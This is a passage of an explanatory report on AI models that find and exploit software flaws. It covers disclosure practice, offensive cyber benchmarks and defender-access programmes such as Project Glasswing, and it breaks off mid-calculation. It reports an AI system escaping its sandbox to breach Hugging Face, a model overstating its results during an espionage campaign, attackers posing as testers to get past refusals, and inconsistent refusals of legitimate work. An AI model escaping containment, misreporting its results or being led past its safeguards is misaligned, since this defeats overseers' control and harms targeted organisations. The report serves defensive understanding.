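# Can critical sectors defend themselves when AI finds and exploits software flaws at scale?

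## Software flaws, security tools and the sectors that depend on them

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program, or in how someone has configured it, that lets a person do something they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's records or take control of a machine. An exploit is a working method or program that uses such a flaw. The usual fix is a patch, which changes the software to remove the flaw but protects only those who install it. Banks, hospitals, water utilities and power companies run software that other organisations wrote, so their security depends on people they mostly do not employ. AI models can now find flaws and write exploits in hours, but the processes for repairing software date from when both took much longer.

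### The life of a flaw

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the handling of a software flaw into discovery, reporting, validation, prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Different people act at each stage, and a delay at any stage leaves users exposed.

A 2026 flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library, illustrates the sequence. Anyone may read wolfSSL's code, and manufacturers build it into their products to protect connections on billions of devices. The mistake was in the code that checks certificates, the digital documents that websites and devices use to prove their identity. It was found by Mythos Preview, a model that the AI developer Anthropic released only to selected defenders in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model also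 built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and so run a fake bank website that customers could not tell from the real one.

At that moment the flaw was a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know of or has not yet fixed. A criminal or an intelligence service that finds a zero-day may keep it for use, but a researcher will normally report it. Many companies encourage reporting with bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders for valid reports. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) points out that most bounty programmes leave the decision to publish with the company. The public may therefore never hear of a flaw that a researcher sold this way.

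The next step is triage, which means checking whether a reported flaw is real, how serious it is and how urgently it needs fixing. Large software makers employ people for this, but many open-source projects rely on volunteers, who have also had to deal with many poor AI-generated reports. Anthropic therefore pays six outside security firms to check most of its models' findings first. The firms reproduce each flaw and reassess its severity, and maintainers receive a detailed report only if the flaw is real. Some maintainers prefer to receive unchecked findings directly.

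wolfSSL's developers had patched the certificate flaw by late May 2026. For a library, however, the first patch is only the start. Each manufacturer that built wolfSSL into a router or a payment terminal has to take the corrected version, test it in its own product and issue an update, and then the owner has to install that update. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, describes the delay between the component's maker and the product's maker as an "upstream gap", and treats a flaw as fixed only when the user has downloaded and installed the update.

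Attackers can exploit a flaw before or after its maker releases a patch. They may find the flaw before the maker does, or learn of it from a leak while the maker is still working on a fix. They can also compare the patched code with the old code to see what was wrong. The flaw remains usable against everyone who has not yet updated. The time between a patch's release and its installation is called the patch gap.

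### Identifiers and severity scores

A flaw that is due to become public usually receives a CVE, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same problem. The certificate flaw in wolfSSL, for example, is CVE-2026-5194. The CVE programme began in 1999. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the non-profit MITRE maintains it with US government sponsorship and shares the task of assigning identifiers with authorised software makers and research groups in many countries.

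Most entries also carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Scores of 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 and above are critical. The score reflects factors such as how complex an attack would be, what access the attacker needs beforehand and how far the damage could extend. It doesn't account for a particular organisation's circumstances, so a critical flaw on a machine with no route to the internet may be less urgent than a medium one on a public login page that criminals are already attacking.

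For this reason, government agencies have moved towards ranking flaws by risk. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to prioritise patches by four factors: whether the machine faces the internet, whether the flaw is in that catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack would give them. The order binds only federal agencies, but CISA recommends the approach to others.

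The number of entries has grown quickly. The monthly counts in *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, add up to about 106,000 for January to November 2026, compared with about 47,800 for all of 2025. These counts of published records are an imperfect guide to how many flaws exist. In 2024 the Linux project began assigning CVEs to thousands of routine fixes, which raised the totals. Many real flaws, however, never get a number. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to open-source projects, while the findings in its ledger carried only 230 CVE records. The forecasters whose work SecurityBrief (2026) covered attributed the rise to changes in how people find and report flaws, including the use of AI, so it does not mean that programmers have become careless.

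Growth on this scale has already changed a service that operators rely on. NIST, the US standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds details to each CVE, such as a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind (NIST, 2026). Since April 2026 it has prioritised flaws that are in CISA's catalogue, in software the federal government uses, or in a defined class of critical software. It still lists other flaws, but has no schedule for adding their details. Scanning tools can use the product lists to identify automatically which of an organisation's machines a flaw affects. Without those lists, a small utility with unusual equipment may now have to do that work by hand or buy the information elsewhere.

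### The 90-day disclosure convention

If someone who finds a software flaw tells only the maker, the maker may do nothing. If they publish it at once, the maker has to act quickly, but attackers learn of the flaw before users have a patch. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes only after a fix is out or a deadline, usually 90 days, has passed.

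The deadline exists because makers were slow to fix flaws without one. Google (2015) also argued that secrecy protected users less than it seemed, since attackers invested more in finding flaws than defenders did and had often already found the same ones. The threat of publication appears to have worked. By July 2019, makers had fixed 1,867 of 1,927 reported flaws within 90 days or a 14-day grace period, and the other 60 had become public without a patch (Project Zero, 2019).

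CERT/CC's default disclosure deadline is 45 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, allows 120. For industrial control systems and embedded devices, *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests 180 days, because updates to such equipment take longer to build and test.

Until November 2026, Project Zero also gave users time to install a patch before it published the details of a flaw. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a maker released a patch on day 83, the details became public 30 days later, on day 113. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) ended that allowance, and Project Zero now publishes 90 days after its report whether or not a patch exists. It will cut the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich argues that several parties using AI are likely to find the same flaw, and that attackers can now work out a flaw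 from its patch almost immediately, so a delay after the patch creates "a false sense of secrecy".

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the company's deadlines to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. The two organisations agree that 90 days is too long, but Silvanovich rejects basing deadlines on severity, arguing that a low score does not make a flaw any harder for attackers to find. She also sees little value in holding back details once a patch is out, whereas Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days before publishing them in full.

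The second difference matters most to operators. Under Project Zero's old rule, a hospital that received a patch on day 83 had 30 days to install it before the details became public. Under the present rule it has seven days, and once the 30-day rule applies, a hospital that receives a patch on day 29 will have one day. If Silvanovich is right about how attackers read patches, the hospital loses little protection against capable attackers, because the old 30 days gave it almost none. It does lose some protection against attackers who wait for a published description.

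Software makers raised objections before Project Zero settled on a gradual change. Some feared that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users to unfixed flaws. Others expected staff to rush to fix flaws with deadlines and neglect more serious ones, or thought that firms that could not meet the deadline would stop trying. Anthropic accepts that flaws in hard-to-deploy software, including critical infrastructure, may need longer, and says it will agree a timetable for these with the maker.

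Finders set these deadlines voluntarily. The law may impose a much shorter deadline when attackers are already using a flaw. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* reporting rules, which have applied since 11 September 2026, require manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours. The warning goes to a national response team, not the public.

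### What security firms sell

Few organisations defend themselves using only tools they built. Security firms sell products for different stages of a flaw's life cycle, and most of the large ones sell several together.

| Product | What it does | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Code scanner | Searches a program's code for flaws | Before release, or before an outsider finds the flaw |
| Vulnerability scanner | Lists the software an organisation runs and matches it against known CVEs | Between disclosure and installation of the patch |
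| Firewall | Blocks network traffic that its rules do not allow | While a flaw remains unpatched, by keeping attackers away from it |
| Endpoint detection and response (EDR) | Watches computers for hostile behaviour and can block it | After an exploit has worked and the intruder begins to act |
| Alert collection | Gathers records and warnings from all of these in one place | During an attack, for the staff who must notice it |
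| Incident response | Sends specialists to trace the intruder, remove them and restore systems | After a break-in |

A vulnerability scanner of this kind cannot warn about a zero-day, because there is no CVE to match. Defence against unknown flaws therefore relies largely on firewalls, which limit what an attacker can reach, and on EDR, which looks for an intruder's actions and does not need to recognise the flaw they used. Both produce alerts that somebody has to judge. The team that does this and responds to attacks is called a security operations centre (SOC). A large company may run its own SOC around the clock, while a smaller one typically pays a security firm for the service or goes without.

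Security products are software too, and have their own flaws. Anthropic's list of vulnerabilities found by its models includes several rated high-severity in ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and Suricata, an open-source tool that inspects network traffic for attacks. Flaws in such tools are a particular problem because the tools have to open and examine whatever an attacker sends.

### How the critical sectors differ

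Governments call a sector critical when its failure would endanger public safety or health, the economy or national security. Organisations in these sectors have very different resources, and many depend on operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and breakers. An office computer can restart overnight to install a patch, but a controller that runs a pump may have no spare to take over during a restart, and its maker may have stopped issuing patches years ago.

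Large banks are generally the best equipped of these organisations. They employ security staff and programmers, run their own security operations centres, and can fix the software they wrote themselves. But many of their newer services depend on old core systems, so a change in one place can cause a failure in another. Although payments have to keep moving, a bank can usually schedule maintenance for a quiet night. Small banks often buy their core systems from an outside supplier and have to wait for that supplier to patch them.

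Hospitals have fewer security staff and a more unusual mix of machines. Scanners, infusion pumps and laboratory equipment stay in service long after their operating systems have become obsolete, and hospitals are often not allowed to alter them without the manufacturer's approval. Hospitals also never close, and although staff can work on paper for a time, care becomes slower and riskier. Taking a system offline to patch it is therefore a clinical decision as well as a technical one.

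Water utilities range from large city companies to small local systems where the person responsible for computers has several other jobs. Their controllers were built to last for decades, often with little thought of hostile traffic. If enough staff still know how, many plants can be run by hand for a while, so they can tolerate computer failures that a bank could not. Staff who can do security work are scarcer.

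Power grid operators usually have specialist engineers and, in North America, mandatory security standards. Their equipment is spread over many substations, some of them remote, and much of it is old. They must keep supply and demand balanced from second to second, and a fault in one area can spread to others. Engineers therefore test changes at length and often install them only during planned outages.

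An operator that cannot patch a system can use a compensating control, a measure that reduces the risk in the meantime, such as isolating the machine from the rest of the network. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* recommends this for systems that nobody can patch without disrupting essential services. But isolation also takes skilled work, and the letter describes security teams in critical infrastructure as historically under-resourced. OpenAI asks security firms to test their defences continuously against the most capable models and to give operators hands-on help. It asks AI developers to provide funding, training and responsible access to those models.

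Can a hospital or a small water utility respond with its existing staff and equipment when flaws and exploits arrive this quickly? What can AI developers and security firms do together to help such defenders and to keep attackers from using the same models?

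## What AI models can do against software and networks

By late 2025, AI models could find unknown flaws in real software and carry out much of an attack, but people still had to direct them and check their work. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the finals of AIxCC, a contest for systems that find and fix flaws automatically. The finalists found 18 zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in open-source software, according to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026). Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Anthropic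 estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The operators, who got Claude to take part by posing as security testers, chose the targets and approved the main steps, sometimes spending only a few minutes on a review after the model had worked for hours. But the model often overstated its results, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it reported.

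Few people dispute that models have improved a great deal since then, but there is disagreement about how much the improvement affects a bank or a hospital. The answer depends partly on which of the models' abilities people have in mind.

### Finding, exploiting and breaking in

To find a flaw, a model has to spot a mistake in a program and show that it has an effect, such as crashing the program. To exploit the flaw, it has to turn that effect into control over the program, and modern browsers and operating systems have several protections against this. Even a working exploit may give an attacker only one machine. To complete the intrusion, the attacker then has to explore the network, get more passwords or permissions, and reach the data or equipment they want before anyone stops them.

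A model can be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Bajaj and colleagues searched for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on web servers, phones and cloud computers. They used an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (an agent is an AI model that can run tools and act on the results). They found about 200 distinct crashes, and more than 20 of the underlying flaws now have CVE numbers. One flaw had gone undetected through four years of automated testing and human review. The agent worked out its cause on its own within hours, but then spent two days trying to exploit it without success. A human expert found a way past the protection blocking the agent, and the agent then completed the exploit with some further guidance.

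A month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic also wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview could do both. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for flaws that would let them run commands on someone else's machine, and they had a working exploit by the next morning.

Access to a running system also helps AI models find flaws. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* summarises tests of Mythos Preview that the security firm XBOW ran with ten experts. The model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. Its performance suffered more without the running system than without the source code, because many flaws arise from a system's configuration or from the way sound components interact. Attackers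 can study open-source code in private, but they risk being noticed when they probe a bank's live systems.

### Writing exploits

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far models get in exploiting a flaw they already know about. It used 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and Edge, with V8's usual protections switched on. Each model received a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so the test resembles an attack during the patch gap, when a fix is public but not yet installed everywhere.

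ExploitBench sets 16 milestones in five tiers. A model has to reach the faulty code, trigger the fault, gain limited control inside the sandbox (a compartment that keeps damage from spreading), escape from the sandbox, and run commands of its choice. Software checks each milestone, so a model gets no credit for just claiming success.

In May 2026, the eight publicly available models in the test could usually reach the faulty code and cause a crash, but seldom got much further. Of the eight, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox, and only on one flaw. Mythos Preview gained full control on 18 of the 41 flaws. The Decoder reports that with occasional hints, Mythos Preview gained full control on 21 flaws and reached an average of 9.9 milestones, while GPT-5.5 gained full control on two and averaged 5.5.

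These results help explain an early disagreement about Mythos Preview. As Epoch AI noted, sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and had been released without causing a catastrophe. But a test on which two models both do well doesn't measure how far apart they are on harder work.

OpenAI soon caught up on the harder work too. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* cites OpenAI's own comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, against 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78% for Claude Mythos 5. These percentages are comparable only with one another and not with milestone counts, since 9.9 milestones out of 16 would be about 62%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% by 1 September.

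A perfect score may partly reflect memory, because the 41 flaws were already public and could have been in the model's training data. So OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public more recently. Astra again gained full control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days in the process. In separate work with human experts, Astra built an exploit that ran commands on the underlying computer after a hardened browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

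On 5 November OpenAI gave selected customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra specialised for security work. The model had already found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and a critical one in Brotli, a popular compression tool (Johnson, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, 2026). Both products' developers have patched the flaws. Mozilla rated the 81 Firefox flaws as high severity, and the model also showed that 30 known problems were worse than previously thought. Earlier AI models had also searched Firefox (凤凰网, *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型*, 2026), so they had evidently missed many flaws.

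Results on Linux show how much AI models have improved at exploiting software flaws. According to OpenAI figures reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber triggered 1,724 Linux flaws in tests and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same supporting software. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that the exploits gave administrator-level access and included at least 10 previously unknown techniques. In the spring, the agent that Bajaj and colleagues used had needed a human expert to finish an exploit.

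GPT-6 Cyber still fails more often than it succeeds on some tests. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit specified flaws, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. It found 40.3% of the flaws in web applications when it couldn't see their source code, compared with 32.0% for GPT-6 Astra. An outsider attacking a bank's own website usually can't see the source code either. These failure rates protect defenders less than they may seem to, because an attacker can try many flaws and may need only one to work.

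### Completing an intrusion

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures both individual skills and whole intrusions. It tests individual skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a self-contained system and retrieve a hidden flag. The challenges have four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level challenges 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

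AISI tests whole intrusions on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where testers can stage an attack. Its corporate range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it, and the attacker starts with access to the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Opus 4.6 never finished and averaged 16 steps.

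Newer models get further in multi-step cyber attacks, and so do models given more computing power. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models at fixed budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in one scenario, The Last Ones, rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens, which takes more money but no extra skill from the user, improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

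AISI's Cooling Tower range, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, is closer to what a water or power company runs. The most recent models in that paper completed at most 1.4 steps on average. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs and The Last Ones in 6.

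Other developers' models were close behind. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) covered AISI's first result for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, which was 2 successes in 10 runs. AISI later reported 3 of 10, and OpenAI reports 7 of 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With only ten runs per model, a difference of one or two successes is weak evidence that one model is better than another, but the rise from none to seven within a few months is stronger evidence of improvement.

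### How quickly models are improving

AISI also tracks the length of the narrow tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which understates what the model could do but keeps results comparable over the years. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

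In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Tasks become nearly three times as long in a year at the first rate and about six times as long at the second. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures models on software engineering. Lyptus Research, which tested attacking skills with ten security professionals, arrived at 5.7 months for the period since 2024, as The Decoder reports in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

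Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI could not measure precisely how much better, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, with the longest taking 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. In May AISI did not know whether this was a single jump or a faster trend. The evidence since then comes from harder tests.

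### Harder tests since September 2026

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that the security firm Irregular ran with OpenAI. The most realistic set, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Nobody planted flaws in these systems, so a model may have to find a zero-day to succeed. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
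|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

One of the zero-days was in a widely used open-source database, and would let anyone who can reach the server over a network run commands on it. Astra still failed most of the Medium and Hard challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In OpenAI's own assessment, however, Astra found a way through a hardened browser. Astra can apparently beat strong protections sometimes, but not reliably.

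AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, produced a more one-sided result. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate corporate, management and research networks. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The range's protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, endpoint protection and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberate route through it. The models' only goal was to gain administrative control of the research network.

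AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

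### What the tests leave out

The most important thing missing from these tests is an active defender. Nobody was watching the network in The Last Ones or Cooling Tower, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection but no security operations centre, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. A bank's round-the-clock security team would have many chances to notice a 15-hour attack, while a small utility with nobody on duty at night would have fewer.

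Zero Energy was also easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' stronger protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. The network was small, with no real users, and used none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

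AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. As Thesis9 points out, the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. This caveat is less reassuring for models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that one such model performed about as well as a leading closed model from June on three other ranges.

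Tests that require models to find their own way in have given lower scores. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) tested six systems on 110 flaws in 15 real web applications and on eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. Some networks had defensive software or honeypots, which are decoys that reveal an intruder. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's programming tool Codex, completed 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks that began inside a network. When the researchers added hints, such as which pages had flaws and of what type, the rates rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. The system therefore failed some tasks because it didn't find the target, but it failed most tasks even with hints.

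Liu and colleagues also found that results varied between runs, and that models broke off partway through long attacks, triggered honeypots and left other warning signs. This inconsistency is a serious problem for an attacker if the first failure alerts the defender, though only a minor one if the attacker can easily try again. But the systems also found flaws the researchers had not included, among them a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular AI program, and altered their attacks to get past defensive software.

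The percentages in *AgentCyberRange* are for models from the spring of 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's consistent success on Zero Energy suggests that newer models are much more reliable. Stealth may be improving more slowly. In Irregular's tests, evasion was the only skill on which GPT-6 Astra did almost exactly as well as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The tests may also understate the danger. AISI notes that models could do better with improved supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance, and it did not measure how much a model helps a skilled attacker. Models have also attacked a real company's systems: in the summer of 2026, OpenAI models taking the ExploitGym test escaped their isolated environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reported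 in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

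## The case for giving defenders the strongest models first

A model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who maintain the software. Anthropic and its partners therefore argue that AI developers should give defenders their strongest models first. Once the software's maker has fixed a flaw and users have installed the patch, attackers cannot exploit that flaw, however good their models become.

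### The argument for a head start

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected models with similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If attackers are going to get these abilities anyway, defenders gain most from having them in the months before attackers do, a period Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* calls "a head start".

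Anthropic also hopes for what it calls "a permanent advantage for defenders". Developers could use such models to check code before they ship it, so that fewer flaws reach users.

*The zero-days are numbered*, by Firefox's maker Mozilla, gives the fullest explanation of why defenders' advantage might last. Mozilla accepts that attackers have had the advantage until now. A browser is too large to defend completely. Automated tools missed many flaws that a human expert could find by reading the code, but experts are scarce. An attacker, who may need only one flaw, could spend months of expert time finding it, while Mozilla had to look for all of them. If a model makes every flaw easy to find, the attacker gains much less from those months of effort.

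Mozilla says that Mythos Preview could find every kind of flaw that people can, and that it found none that an elite researcher could not have found. Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all. Its second observation supports this conclusion less than the first does, because a later model could still find flaws that neither people nor Mythos Preview would recognise.

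The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, treats it as uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more, but lists decisions about access to models among the things that will affect the balance. Anthropic tried to influence the balance in this way with Project Glasswing.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners. Four were software and cloud companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), three made chips or network equipment (NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), and two were security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other two were the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, the launch partners were already using the model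 in March.

Most of the twelve make operating systems, browsers, cloud services, network equipment or security products that other organisations depend on. Only one is a bank, and none is a hospital or a utility. But when one of these suppliers fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the patch benefits, including a hospital that has never used the model.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once these run out, participants pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $2.5 million to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

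Partners may use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected this work to include searching code, testing compiled programs without their source code, securing endpoints, and penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its defences. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

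The partners' version of Mythos Preview lacked the extra safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. It still refused some legitimate work, according to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), but it was inconsistent and might accept a request it had previously turned down. Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for millions of websites, concluded that any public version would need extra safeguards.

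IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic chose organisations whose code many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic did not publish a list, but BT announced that it had joined, the first UK company to do so publicly (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*). The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had access (cited in SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*).

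Glasswing has since become part of a larger effort. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that customers could use the successor model, Mythos 5, through security products that return a suggested patch or an alert but don't let customers instruct the model directly. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. In October it reorganised its trusted access programme, which gives vetted security workers models with fewer restrictions, into three tiers.

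Under the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the top tier is for high-risk testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Glasswing members enter it without a new review, while Anthropic and the US government vet other applicants together. Anthropic directs most critical infrastructure operators to the lowest tier, which covers work such as responding to attacks and checking reported flaws. All three tiers include the newest model, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is about a third of the original Glasswing price.

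The US government suspended all use of Mythos 5 for a time under an export control directive. Anthropic then restored access for some US organisations with the government's approval. A defender whose plans depend on one restricted model therefore runs some risk of losing it.

### What the partners found

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

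Mozilla tested an early version of Mythos Preview under an existing collaboration with Anthropic. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws found by the model, compared with 22 found by Opus 4.6 and fixed in Firefox 148. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Even with high-severity flaws, an attacker usually has to combine several to get past Firefox's layers of protection and take over a computer. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

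Some of the flaws had survived for decades. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic withholds the details because attackers could use them before users have installed patches. Cloudflare's experience partly supports Schneier, because other leading models found "a fair number" of the same bugs. But they usually failed to combine those bugs into a working attack, which Mythos Preview could do.

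Public records support the claim that access led firms to find more flaws. Mosk found that firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it. But finding more flaws does not by itself make anyone safer because, as Mosk points out, finding a flaw is valuable only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it.

### A simple model of the race

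A short calculation can separate these effects. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for any real program.

Suppose a program has N flaws. Attackers find a share a of them, and defenders find a share d. Of the flaws that defenders find, a share f gets a fix that users install in time. The number that attackers can use is:

Usable flaws = N × a × (1 − d × f)

N × a is the number of flaws attackers find. Defenders remove a share d × f of all flaws in time, so multiplying by 1 − d × f gives the number attackers can still use.

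If there are 100 flaws (N = 100), suppose attackers without the new model find 10 of them (a = 0.1). Defenders with the model find 60 (d = 0.6) and fix them all in time (f = 1). On average, the defenders' fixes will remove six of the attackers' ten flaws, leaving four usable.

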